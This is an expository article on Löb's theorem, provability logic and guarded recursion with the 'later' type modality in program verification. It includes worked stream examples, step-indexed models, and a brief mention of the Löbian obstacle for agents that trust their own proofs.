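# Löb's rule in guarded recursion and program verification, and what it shows about self-trusting agents

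## What does Löb's theorem say, and why does it trouble a reasoner that trusts its own proofs?

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. It states that if a system proves "if A is provable in this system, then A", then the system also proves A. The German mathematician Martin Löb published it in 1955. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent, reasonably strong system of arithmetic proves its own consistency, is a special case. Computer scientists have since adopted a rule of almost the same form for reasoning about programs that call themselves. In AI safety, researchers have found the theorem itself to be an obstacle to designing agents that act on what they can prove.

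### Formal systems and the provability box

A formal system consists of a precise language, some axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which describes the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

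The language of Peano arithmetic has terms for numbers but not for sentences or proofs. In 1931, Kurt Gödel worked around this by giving every sentence and proof a code number. "The number p codes a correct proof of the sentence with code x" then becomes an arithmetical relation between p and x, and "there is a p that codes a proof of A" becomes an ordinary but very long sentence of arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate that sentence as □A and call □ the provability box. The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), remarks that the trick is less strange now than in Gödel's day, because computers also store programs as binary numbers.

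It is easy to run together three things here. A is a sentence, perhaps about primes. □A is another sentence, about the existence of a number that codes a proof. And "the system proves A", written ⊢ A, is a fact about the system that someone observes from outside it. The derivability conditions connect the three:

1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A. Whatever the system proves, it also proves to be provable.
2. ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). The system proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the step from "A implies B" and A to B.
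3. ⊢ □A → □□A. The first condition holds as a theorem inside the system.

Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) listed five conditions, four of them taken from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Löb added the fifth, which is the third condition above and takes the most work to prove. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) notes that the standard proof uses a stronger result, which is roughly that the system proves that it can prove any true statement of the form "some number passes this mechanical check".

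That work is hard to avoid. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, wanted a short machine-checked proof of the theorem in Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Starting from an axiom that every function is computable, they quickly obtained a predicate that can be proved of a sentence exactly when that sentence is provable. This was enough for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem but not for Löb's theorem, which depends on what the system proves about provability as well as on which sentences are provable.

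The principle □A → A, "if A is provable, then A", is plausible but missing from the list. The soundness schema consists of all such statements, one for each sentence A. If the system is sound, they are all true.

### The theorem and its proof

Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that a consistent system cannot prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Intuition gives no help, since the sentence could be provable and true or unprovable and false without any apparent conflict. Löb's answer was that it is always provable. His first draft treated only Henkin's sentence, and a footnote credits the referee with suggesting the general formulation that now bears Löb's name:

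*If ⊢ □A → A, then ⊢ A.*

Henkin's question is settled at once, because a sentence equivalent to its own provability certainly follows from its own provability.

The proof also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property of code numbers that the system can express, there is a sentence that the system proves equivalent to "my own code number has this property". Let H be such a sentence for the property "if the sentence with this code number is provable, then A". Now assume ⊢ □A → A and argue as follows.

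1. ⊢ H ↔ (□H → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ □(H → (□H → A)), by the first condition applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. ⊢ □H → □(□H → A), by the second condition.
4. ⊢ □H → (□□H → □A), by the second condition again.
5. ⊢ □H → □□H, by the third condition.
6. ⊢ □H → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. ⊢ □H → A, from line 6 and the assumption □A → A.
8. ⊢ H, from line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
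9. ⊢ □H, by the first condition.
10. ⊢ A, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any A. The proof first uses the assumption at line 7, to get "A" from "A is provable", and the conclusion follows in three more short steps.

Löb ended his paper with a paradox that has the same structure as the proof. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A follows. That is what B asserts, so B is true, and so is A, whatever A may be. Haskell Curry had published a paradox of this kind in 1942. If we replace provability with truth, line 7 holds automatically, since "if A is true, then A" holds for every A, and the argument then proves everything. "If A is provable, then A" is not automatically available in the same way, so the argument instead shows that the system can prove this step only when it can also prove A.

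Priest is dissatisfied with this division. He holds that the statements □A → A are true by the meaning of "prove", so a good axiom system for arithmetic ought to prove them all. In his essay in Inference, he points to inconsistent arithmetics that do. They are built on a logic in which a contradiction does not entail everything and modus ponens fails. This blocks Löb's proof, which uses modus ponens at line 10. But modus ponens is one of the most basic inferences in mathematics, and almost all work on the theorem keeps it and gives up the schema □A → A.

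The system can also carry out Löb's argument internally, with the assumption itself placed inside a box. The result is the formula

□(□A → A) → □A.

Adding this formula to the basic modal logic K, which has the first derivability condition as a rule and the second as an axiom, gives the provability logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb. GL proves the third condition, so it need not be a separate axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the formula first appeared in modal notation in 1963, in a paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that a modal formula is a theorem of GL exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every arithmetical sentence of that form.

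GL can also be used to show that H, the self-referential sentence in the proof, is equivalent to □A → A, the soundness statement for A. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975 that if a letter p occurs in a formula only under boxes, then the equation "p is equivalent to this formula" has a solution that does not mention p, and that all solutions are provably equivalent. For the equation that defines H, the solution is □A → A, because GL makes □(□A → A) equivalent to □A, so that □H → A reduces to □A → A.

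### What a consistent system cannot prove about itself

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The soundness statement for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, which means that ⊥ is not provable, or in other words that the system is consistent. When A is ⊥, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that if the system proves its own consistency, then it proves a contradiction. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that a course can just as well prove Löb's theorem first and derive Gödel's as a corollary.

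A consistent system therefore cannot prove its whole soundness schema, since the schema includes the case of ⊥. Löb's theorem identifies which cases the system can prove. If A is a theorem, the system proves □A → A trivially, because anything implies a theorem. If A is not a theorem, the system cannot prove □A → A. The provable cases are therefore redundant, since the system already proves A in each of them. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", but not "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". The unprovable cases also include some where A is true. Peano arithmetic cannot prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a truth about colourings of finite sets, so it also cannot prove that a proof of that theorem would be correct. Adding the missing statements as axioms produces a stronger system with a new provability box, and Löb's theorem applies to that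 system too.

The box need not mean provability in arithmetic. The logician Raymond Smullyan read it as "the reasoner believes", and Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies this reading to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has □A → A as an axiom because nobody knows a falsehood. It also satisfies the three conditions, so once the language contains a sentence like H for each A, the ten lines above prove every A. The usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces that axiom with a much weaker one, that the agent never believes a contradiction. This is the soundness statement for ⊥, □⊥ → ⊥, so with a sentence like H for ⊥, the same ten lines prove ⊥, from which every A follows.

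Defenders of these logics can reply that their languages contain no sentence like H. Ahrenbach answers that self-reference already appears in common knowledge, which is standardly defined as "A holds, and everybody knows that this is common knowledge". This example is too weak, because S5 with common knowledge has models, and the trouble starts only when the self-reference is on the left of an implication, as it is in H. But the defence fails for a reasoner that can do arithmetic and whose beliefs are the theorems of a definite formal system, because the diagonal lemma guarantees that its language contains a sentence like H.

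### Proofs as programs

Wadler's *Propositions as Types* describes a correspondence between logic and programming at three levels. Propositions correspond to types, proofs of a proposition to programs of that type, and simplifying a proof to running a program. A type is a classification such as "whole number" or "function from numbers to texts", which a compiler checks before the program runs. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of A → B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The contradiction ⊥ corresponds to a type with no values, and a programming language is consistent as a logic if no program has that type.

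Consistency in this sense ordinarily depends on every program halting. Alonzo Church designed the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, partly as a foundation for logic, but in the 1930s his students Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser found that the logic was inconsistent. Church fixed this by adding types that forbid applying a function to itself. With these types, every program halts. Wadler concludes that the same version of the calculus can't serve as both a logic and a general programming language, because a language that can express every computation contains programs that never halt, which makes it unusable as a logic.

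The culprit is general recursion. A fixed-point operator has the type

(A → A) → A.

A fixed-point combinator takes a function f and returns a value x with x = f(x), and programmers use it to define functions that call themselves. The identity function returns its input unchanged and has type A → A for every A, so applying the combinator to it gives a program of type A for any A, including ⊥. This program runs forever, because computing its value requires first computing that same value. A type checker still accepts it, and if types are read as propositions, it counts as a proof of every proposition.

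Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, read the provability box □A as the type of syntax trees (in effect, source code) for programs of type A. A program of type □A → A is then an interpreter, since it takes source code and returns the value that the code computes. Under this reading, a language in which every program halts and Löb's theorem holds cannot contain an interpreter for itself that works at every type. Kavvos (2021), in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb Axiom*, notes that if a language has both the GL axiom and □A → A, every type has a program. Boxing the interpreter gives □(□A → A), applying the axiom gives □A, and running the interpreter on that gives A.

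Without its boxes, Löb's rule is the type of the fixed-point operator, and its proof resembles that operator's definition. Neel Krishnaswami (2016), in *Löb's theorem is almost Y combinator*, wrote out the proof as a program and found the Y combinator, Curry's device for producing recursion, with some quoting and unquoting added. In the version without boxes, if g(r) = f(r(r)), then g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f. In Löb's proof, line 7 constructs the function g, line 8 shows that g is itself a proof of H, and line 10 applies g to its own source code. The boxes keep this argument from proving every statement, because self-reference goes through the quoted form of a program, and the logic has no general way to turn the quoted form back into the program itself.

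Before an agent relies on its own future proofs, or hands its work to a successor with the same axioms, it seems to need the soundness schema, which says that whatever such proofs establish is true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) records that early work on agents of this kind ran into serious trouble with Löb's theorem, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. Yet engineers who verify software use a rule that nLab's *Löb's theorem* writes as (▷A → A) → A, where ▷A means roughly that A holds one step later. They use it every day to prove that recursive programs are correct, and no contradiction follows. The puzzle is why an inference that causes trouble for the agent is safe for the engineers, and whether the agent could use whatever makes it safe.

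## How does a "later" type make self-reference safe in programs?

Rocq and Agda are both programming languages and logics, so they cannot offer the general fixed-point operator (A → A) → A, which would give a proof of every proposition. They accept recursion only in forms that a checker can recognise as safe. For infinite data, the checker examines where the recursive call appears in the program's text.

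A stream is an infinite list. No program finishes computing one, but a good definition is productive, meaning that every finite prefix takes only finite time to compute. As Danielsson (2010), in *Beating the Productivity Checker Using Embedded Languages*, explains, Agda and Coq (now Rocq) let a definition call itself as long as a constructor guards each call. For streams, the constructor is the operation that puts one element in front. Write (n, s) for the stream that starts with n and continues with s, and compare two definitions:

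s = (0, map (+1) s)

t = (0, tail t)

The stream s is 0, 1, 2 and so on, since adding one to every element of s gives the rest of s. The stream t gets stuck after the 0, because its second element is defined as itself. Bizjak, Grathwohl and colleagues (2016), in *Guarded Dependent Type Theory with Coinductive Types*, note that Coq requires the recursive call to be directly under the constructor. In both definitions the call is an argument of another function, so Coq rejects s along with t. Atkey and McBride, in *Productive coprogramming with guarded recursion*, complain that such checks are not compositional. Moving part of an accepted definition into a helper function can make the checker reject it.

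Nakano (2000), in *A Modality for Recursion*, proposed to control recursion through types instead. The long version, *A modal typing system for self-referential programs and specifications* (Nakano, 2017), opens with a puzzle from object-oriented programming. Numbers are objects, each with a method that takes another number and returns the sum. Zero's method returns its argument unchanged. A program can add x and y by calling x's method on y or y's method on x, and both ways meet the same specification. The successor of x is defined as an object whose method, given y, adds x to the successor of y. Calling one's method on zero therefore computes zero plus one. If addition calls the left-hand number's method, this calls zero's method on one, which returns one. If addition calls the right-hand number's method, this calls one's method on zero again, and the computation never ends. The successor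 works with only one of the two addition programs, though both meet the specification, so the specification must be leaving something out.

The type of these objects also refers to itself to the left of an arrow, because the method takes a number object as its argument. Logicians call this a negative occurrence, and allowing it without restriction leads to a version of Russell's paradox. If a language allows the type S = S → A, then the function λx. x x, which applies its argument to itself, has type S → A. That type is S, so the function can take itself as its argument, and the result has type A, whatever A is. The usual remedy is to forbid negative occurrences. *Type Inference for Nakano's Modality* criticizes this remedy for also excluding fixed-point combinators and methods like the one above.

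### Nakano's modality

Suppose we want to show that a recursive program f = F(f) meets a specification S. Nakano's plan is to find a sequence of weaker specifications S₀, S₁, S₂, … that tighten towards S, with S₀ so weak that every program meets it. For a stream, Sₙ might require only the first n elements to appear. If F turns any program that meets Sₙ into one that meets Sₙ₊₁, then f meets all of them, and therefore S.

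F does the same thing at every n, so Nakano replaced the numbers in the notation with an operator on types, written •. A program has type •S at stage n + 1 if it has type S at stage n, and every program has type •S at stage 0. F then has type •S → S.

Nakano called • the approximation modality. Most authors now call it "later" and write ▷. The modern presentation has three operations:

next : A → ▷A

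⊛ : ▷(A → B) → ▷A → ▷B

lob : (▷A → A) → A

The operation next delays something that is available now. The operation ⊛ applies a function that arrives one step from now to an argument that arrives one step from now, and the result arrives with them. The operation lob is the old fixed-point operator with a delay in its type: the function it receives must build an A while its own result is still a step away. Two equations describe how these operations compute:

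lob(f) = f(next(lob(f)))

next(g) ⊛ next(a) = next(g(a))

Bizjak and colleagues write `fix` instead of `lob`, and they call it Löb induction when the resulting term is a proof. This kind of recursion, in which every self-reference is under ▷, is called guarded recursion.

The system stays consistent because it has no general operation of type ▷A → A. If it had one, called now, then lob(now) would be a program of type A for every A, just like the old operator applied to the identity function. The identity function has type A → A but not ▷A → A, so lob does not accept it.

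Programs in Nakano's own calculus are ordinary lambda terms, without next or ⊛. Every program of type A also has type ▷A. Nakano proved that a program always produces some output if it has a type that not every program has, but left open whether a computer can always check the types.

With the "later" type, the two addition programs for number objects no longer have the same type. Each object's method takes a ▷Nat and returns a ▷Nat, so adding by x's method needs x now and y later, while adding by y's method needs y now and x later. In the definition of the successor, the result of the recursive call is available only later. The addition program that terminates still type-checks under this restriction. The other fails because its result is under two delays where the definition allows one.

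Nakano noted a similarity to provability logic in the 2000 paper but suggested no concrete relationship, according to the blog post *The type derivation of the 'guarded recursive' version of the Y combinator*. The long version of the paper establishes one. When its types are read as formulas, Nakano's calculus becomes a fragment of the Gödel–Löb logic GL with two added axioms. The fragment uses only implication and the modality, and it lacks the law of excluded middle. The first axiom is the completeness principle A → ▷A, which is the type of next. The second, (▷A → ▷B) → ▷(A → B), simplifies the system, though Nakano sees no practical significance in it so far.

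### Negative self-reference, one step behind

No set S can satisfy S = S → Bool, where Bool has two elements. A set with s elements has 2ˢ functions into Bool, and by Cantor's theorem 2ˢ is larger than s even when s is infinite. But the type S = ▷S → Bool is legal. The blog post works it out stage by stage, starting with a single element at stage 0. At each later stage, the S on the right refers to the previous stage, so stage 1 consists of the 2 functions from a one-element set to Bool. Stage 2 has 4 elements and stage 3 has 16. The ▷ has turned an equation with no solution into a recurrence, which can always be computed from its starting value. This picture is simplified, because a full model must also say how the elements at one stage relate to those at the previous stage. A type checker only has to make sure that every recursive occurrence is under a ▷, whichever side of an arrow it is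 on.

Types of this kind are strong enough to define lob, so a language that has them need not take it as a primitive. Given f : ▷A → A, let S = ▷S → A and

g = λx. f(x ⊛ next(x)).

If x has type ▷S, which unfolds to ▷(▷S → A), then next(x) has type ▷▷S and x ⊛ next(x) has type ▷A. Without the delay, self-application produced an A outright. Here the A comes one step late, and it takes f to get from there to an A that is available now. So g has type ▷S → A, which is S, and g(next(g)) has type A. By the equation for ⊛,

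g(next(g)) = f(next(g) ⊛ next(next(g))) = f(next(g(next(g)))),

which is the equation that lob(f) has to satisfy. Nakano reaches the same result by giving Curry's Y combinator, unaltered, the type (▷A → A) → A. The type S has the same form as the sentence H in Löb's proof, which was equivalent to □H → A.

### A stream, step by step

The type of guarded streams of natural numbers is

Str = Nat × ▷Str,

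a pair of a number that is available now and a further stream that is available one step later. The function head has type Str → Nat, and tail has type Str → ▷Str.

To get the stream 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can define a function "from" that takes a number n and returns the stream that counts upwards from n. The recursion is at the type Nat → Str:

from = lob(λr. λn. (n, r ⊛ next(n + 1)))

The variable r stands for "from" itself, one step late, and has type ▷(Nat → Str). The number n + 1 is available now, so next delays it to match. Then r ⊛ next(n + 1) has type ▷Str, as the second half of the pair requires. The equation for lob puts next(from) in place of r, and the equation for ⊛ moves the application inside next:

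from(n) = (n, next(from) ⊛ next(n + 1)) = (n, next(from(n + 1)))

Starting from 0 and using this three times gives

from(0) = (0, next(from(1)))

= (0, next((1, next(from(2)))))

= (0, next((1, next((2, next(from(3)))))))

Each unfolding produces a number before it reaches another recursive call.

The type checker also accepts s and rejects t, the streams introduced at the beginning of this section. Let x, of type ▷Str, stand for the recursive reference. The function map (+1) has type Str → Str, so next(map (+1)) ⊛ x has type ▷Str and the definition of s type-checks. Since tail has type Str → ▷Str, next(tail) ⊛ x has type ▷▷Str, which is one delay too many, and the definition of t fails. The checker needs only the types of map and tail, not their definitions.

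### Why filter does not pass

The function filter takes a test p and a stream, and keeps the elements that pass the test. The obvious definition is

filter p = lob(λr. λs. if p(head(s)) then (head(s), r ⊛ tail(s)) else r ⊛ tail(s)).

When the head satisfies p, the result is a pair of type Str. When it doesn't, the program drops the head and makes the recursive call, which has type ▷Str instead of the required Str. The type checker therefore rejects the program, correctly, because filter may never find the next element. If p is "less than 3" and the stream is 0, 1, 2 and so on, filter returns three numbers and then searches forever for a fourth.

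The checker also rejects harmless cases, such as keeping the even numbers, because the type Str doesn't indicate whether another suitable element is coming. Coq users had this problem when they formalised the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by repeatedly filtering out multiples. *Inductive and Coinductive Components of Corecursive Functions in Coq* (2008) recounts that they split filter into an inductive component for the search, which has to end, and a coinductive component for the infinite output.

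Nakano handles the sieve by counting delays. In a version of the calculus extended with arithmetic, the stream of primes has a type in which the number of ▷s after each prime equals the gap to the next one: one after 2, two after 3, four after 7. Each number the sieve skips uses up a delay, and the type has exactly as many as the sieve needs. Such types contain facts about primes, which someone must prove. Nakano admits that the modality does not reduce the inherent difficulty of showing that a program keeps producing output, but it lets one reason about this from the types of the program's parts, without tracing the computation.

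### Clocks and "always"

Guarded streams are awkward to use. The first element has type Nat, the second ▷Nat and the third ▷▷Nat, so without an operation ▷A → A, a program can't get the third element as a plain number. Atkey and McBride conclude that guarded recursion by itself is unsuitable for programming with infinite data. It even rules out the harmless function that returns every other element of a stream, because the recursive call would have to work on the tail of the tail, which has type ▷▷Str, and the definition allows only one delay.

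Atkey and McBride's answer is to attach each ▷ to a named time line, called a clock. The type ▷^κ A means "A, one step later on clock κ", and Str^κ is the type of streams with their delays on κ. A program of type ∀κ.A works for every choice of clock. For such programs Bizjak and colleagues can define an operation that removes a delay:

force : ∀κ.▷^κ A → ∀κ.A

The force operation is a restricted form of the forbidden step from ▷A to A. It applies only to a program whose type begins with ∀κ, and a program can have such a type only if it depends on no assumption that mentions κ. Inside lob, a program works under an assumption of type ▷^κ A, which mentions κ, so force cannot be used on that assumption. The delay can therefore be removed only once a program has finished defining itself.

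An ordinary stream is then an element of Stream = ∀κ.Str^κ, and with force its tail is again an ordinary stream, available now. The every-other function takes an ordinary stream s and builds a guarded one:

everyOther = lob(λr. λs. (head(s), r ⊛ next(tail(tail(s)))))

The input no longer has any delays, so tail(tail(s)) has type Stream and a single next is enough. The definition works for any clock, and quantifying over κ at the end turns its output into an ordinary stream too. Bizjak and colleagues cite Rasmus Møgelberg's theorem that types built this way correspond exactly to the standard infinite data types of set theory.

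*The Guarded Lambda-Calculus* (2016) keeps a single timeline and adds a "constant" modality ■, which makes everything available now. A program may introduce ■ or remove a ▷ only if every ▷ in the types of everything it depends on is already under a ■. Nakano's long version has a similar "always" operator, !, where !A means that A holds at every stage. The types !▷A and !A are equivalent. If ▷A holds at every stage, it holds at stage n + 1, so A holds at stage n.

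The same operator, !, also removes delays from the results of functions that terminate. John McCarthy's 91 function returns x − 10 if x is above 100 and otherwise computes f(f(x + 11)), which always equals 91. For an input n up to 100, Nakano's typing puts the result under 101 − n delays, and ! removes them all. The function makes 2(101 − n) recursive calls for such an input, so the number of delays is not its running time.

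### Recent variants

Proof assistants have begun to include the "later" modality. *Mechanising Denotational Semantics in Agda* (2026) reports that Agda implements part of a type theory with clocks, and *Garlene* (2026) brings guarded recursion to the proof assistant Lean.

Cerda and Dal Lago's *Staying Productive Under the Palm Trees* (August 2026) shows that ▷ need not be built into a type system. In the paper's system, functions carry a grade, a number that records how soon they use their argument. A function of type !₁A ⊸ B uses its A no earlier than one step from now. Delays add up when uses are nested, and if a program uses an argument several times, the grade reflects the earliest use. A type may refer to itself only behind a grade above zero. The paper defines ▷A as (!₁A ⊸ ⊥) → ⊥, where ⊥ is a type with no values, and writes next, ⊛ and lob as ordinary programs. It also proves that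 every well-typed program is productive. The system has no clocks, so it cannot express everything that clocked systems can, but it can vary the delay between the elements of a stream. For example, a function that merges neighbouring elements in pairs turns a stream with delay 1 into a stream with delay 2.

The modality also has a use in statistics. *Stochastic Summaries* (Stanek and Murali, 2026) presents Tali, a language for programs that generate random lists and trees, designed for calculating the exact probability that a program generates a given value. A program might toss a coin to decide whether to add an element to a list, toss another to decide whether to stop if it adds nothing, and call itself again if it does neither. That last call adds nothing to the list, so it could happen any number of times while the program generates a given result, and no finite unfolding of the program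 gives the exact probability. In Tali, each recursive call adds at least one delay and only a constructor removes one, so the type checker rejects a recursive call that adds nothing. The same rule excludes filters over infinite streams. Stanek and Murali prove that, for well-typed programs, the observed value limits how many unfoldings the exact calculation needs. The calculation can still be slow, because exact inference over coin tosses is #P-hard, so nobody expects an efficient general method.

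## Why is Löb induction sound, and is it the same principle as Löb's theorem?

When A stands for a proposition, the type of lob, (▷A → A) → A, becomes a logical law called Löb induction. The law looks too strong, because without the ▷ it would prove everything, and because it concludes A itself, whereas the provability formula □(□A → A) → □A concludes only □A. To show that the law is consistent, we need an interpretation of ▷ that makes it true for every A and leaves ⊥ false. *Circular lists in Iris ∗ deduction rules of ▷* (Bergwerf, 2022) studies a very simple one, in which truth values are numbers.

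### Truth values that count steps

Suppose we can check the statement "this program does not crash" only by running the program for a limited number of steps. The statement holds at step index i if the program does not crash within its first i steps. For a program that crashes on its third step, it holds at indices 0, 1 and 2 and fails from 3 onwards. A statement like this that holds at one index also holds at every smaller index, so a single value is enough to describe where it holds. The value is k if the statement holds at exactly the indices below k, and ∞ if it holds at every index. Only statements with value ∞ are valid.

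Bergwerf calculates with these values as follows. ⊥ has value 0. "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger. ▷A has a value one higher than A's, or ∞ if A has value ∞. If A and B have values a and b, then A → B has value ∞ when a ≤ b and value b otherwise.

The rule for ▷ corresponds to adding one harmless step to the start of the program, so that it crashes on the fourth step instead of the third. At index 0 there are no steps left to run, so ▷A holds there whatever A is. The implication A → B holds at index i if B holds at every index up to i where A holds. This rule ensures that the implication, like every other statement, keeps holding at smaller indices. If a ≤ b, B holds wherever A does, so the implication holds at every index. If a > b, A holds at index b but B does not, so the implication holds only at the b smaller indices.

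Now let P have value 3.

| Step index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and above | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 3 |
| ▷P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 4 |
| ▷P → P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 3 |
| (▷P → P) → P | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ∞ |

Since 4 is greater than 3, ▷P → P has the same value as P, which is 3. Both sides of the implication in the last row are therefore 3, so its value is ∞. The same happens for any finite k, because k + 1 is always greater than k, and if P has value ∞, so does everything in the table. So ▷P → P always has the same value as P, and Löb induction always has value ∞. Bergwerf proves that the other rules of the logic are also sound for these values. Since ⊥ has value 0, no proof that uses Löb induction can derive it.

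For intuition, suppose a program loops forever by taking one harmless step and returning to where it started. Let P be the statement that it does not crash. P holds with i + 1 steps to go if it holds with i steps to go, so P is equivalent to ▷P. Its value k must therefore satisfy k = k + 1, which is true only of k = ∞.

The logic of this model is not classical. With P = 3, the negation ¬P, which abbreviates P → ⊥, has value 0, so "P or ¬P" has value 3 instead of ∞. The model does satisfy all of intuitionistic logic, which is logic without the law of excluded middle. It also satisfies a comparison law specific to numbers. For any A and B, either A → B or ▷B → A holds, because either a ≤ b or b + 1 ≤ a. Bergwerf proved in Coq that this law, together with the standard rules for ▷, is enough to derive every valid formula, and that a program can decide validity by trying finitely many values.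 Clouston and Goré (2015), in *Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees*, had already given a different complete set of rules for the same valid formulas and shown that deciding validity is coNP-complete, about as hard as recognising the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic.

### Induction with the index hidden

The validity of ▷P → P means that P holds at index 0, because ▷P always holds there, and that P holds at i + 1 whenever it holds at i. Ordinary induction then gives P at every index. In the lecture *Later Modality*, Birkedal (2017) justifies the rule for Iris by the same induction on step indices, although the truth of an Iris proposition also depends on resources such as memory. Löb induction is therefore mathematical induction without writing the index. It has no separate base case because ▷P is true at index 0 by definition.

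Clouston and Goré's argument relies on what they call a last refuter, which is the smallest index at which P fails. If P fails anywhere, there is such an index. At that index ▷P holds and P does not, so ▷P → P fails as well. Hence if ▷P → P never fails, neither does P. The only fact about numbers that the argument depends on is that one cannot count down forever.

Provability logic has models with the same feature. A Kripke model consists of "worlds" with arrows between them, and □A holds at a world if A holds at every world its arrows lead to. Shillito, van der Giessen and colleagues (2023), in *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic*, recall that the GL axiom characterises the models in which any world reachable from another by two arrows is also reachable from it by one, and no path of arrows goes on forever. In the step-indexed model, the arrows lead from each index to all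 the smaller ones.

The justifications still differ. The designer of a program logic can choose a meaning for ▷ that makes induction work. The meaning of □ was fixed before anybody asked whether it obeyed Löb's axiom, since □A is a particular sentence of arithmetic about code numbers of proofs. That sentence contains no decreasing counter to do induction on, so Löb had to find the self-referential sentence H to show that □ behaves as if there were one.

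### From propositions to types

Numbers are enough to interpret propositions, but lob also constructs streams and functions. *First steps in synthetic guarded domain theory* (Birkedal, Møgelberg and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2011) interprets these using a structure called the topos of trees. A type X is a sequence of sets X(1), X(2), X(3) and so on, where X(n) is the type as it appears after n steps of examination. A function from each X(n + 1) to X(n) discards whatever the extra step revealed. For streams of numbers, X(n) contains the lists of length n, and the function drops the last entry. Lines drawn from each element to its shortened version form a forest of trees, which explains the name.

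The type ▷X is the same sequence shifted by one place. Its first set has a single element, which carries no information, and its (n + 1)th set is X(n). The operation next consists of the functions that discard information. A program f of type ▷X → X therefore consists of an element x₁ of X(1) and a function from X(n) to X(n + 1) for each n. We compute lob(f) by starting with x₁, applying the function from X(1) to X(2), then the one from X(2) to X(3), and so on. This is ordinary recursion on n, and it leaves no choice at any stage, so f has exactly one fixed point.

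Clouston and Goré identify the truth values of this topos with 0, 1, 2, … and ∞, the values in Bergwerf's model. Birkedal and colleagues prove that A → ▷A and Löb induction hold in its logic. They also give the example of a program that returns to the same state after one step. Löb induction immediately shows that this program meets every specification of its result, because it never produces a result.

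A model can have a lob for programs without validating Löb induction for propositions. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (Visser and Litak, 2024) gives an example in which a type is a complete metric space, which is a set of points with distances between them and no missing limit points. A program is a function that never increases distances, and ▷X is X with every distance multiplied by a fixed factor, say one half. A program from ▷X to X then at least halves distances in X, so by Banach's theorem on contractions it has exactly one fixed point, and lob exists. But a proposition about X is a subspace of X, and shrinking the distances does not move any points in or out of it, so ▷P is the same as P. The premise ▷P → P therefore always holds, and Löb induction would wrongly imply that every subspace is the whole space.

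Visser and Litak also give three conditions that together exclude this case. The conditions are that the model is a topos (roughly, that it has its own type of truth values), that guarded fixed points are unique, and that ▷ preserves constructions such as pairs and the solution sets of equations. The topos of trees satisfies all three.

### The two modalities side by side

In the table below, ○ stands for ▷ in the middle column and □ in the right-hand column. "Yes" means the principle holds for all A and B.

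| Principle | ▷ in the step-indexed model | □ as provability in Peano arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation: from ⊢ A infer ⊢ ○A | yes | yes |
| Distribution: ○(A → B) → (○A → ○B) | yes | yes |
| Converse distribution: (○A → ○B) → ○(A → B) | yes | no |
| Completeness principle: A → ○A | yes | no |
| Soundness schema: ○A → A | only if A is valid | only if A is a theorem |
| Löb's theorem: from ⊢ ○A → A infer ⊢ A | yes | yes |
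| Löb's axiom inside the box: ○(○A → A) → ○A | yes | yes |
| Löb's axiom outside the box: (○A → A) → A | yes | no |
| Consistency: ¬○⊥ | false | true but not provable |
| Stripping: from ⊢ ○A infer ⊢ A | yes | yes |
| Excluded middle: A or ¬A | no | yes |

Löb's theorem restricts the soundness schema for □, and the schema for ▷ is restricted in the same way. In the step-indexed model, ▷A → A has the same value as A, so it is valid only when A is. Löb induction does not avoid this restriction, because ▷A → A is a theorem only when A is.

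Converse distribution, one of the two axioms that Nakano's calculus adds to GL, holds in the step-indexed model because adding 1 to both a and b does not change which is larger. Clouston and Goré note that the axiom depends on the indices forming a single line and can fail in models with branches. For provability, the axiom fails when A is ¬□⊥ and B is ⊥. Peano arithmetic proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which is Gödel's second theorem stated inside the system. Converse distribution would then give □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. Peano arithmetic would therefore prove the false statement that it proves its own inconsistency, but it proves no false statements of this kind.

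### What the completeness principle adds

Most of the remaining differences come from whether the principle A → ○A holds. It holds for ▷ because applying ▷ to a statement with value k gives a larger value, or equivalently because a statement that survives i + 1 steps also survives i. For □, it would mean that every true statement has a proof. Peano arithmetic proves A → □A when A has the form "some number passes this mechanical check", but not in general.

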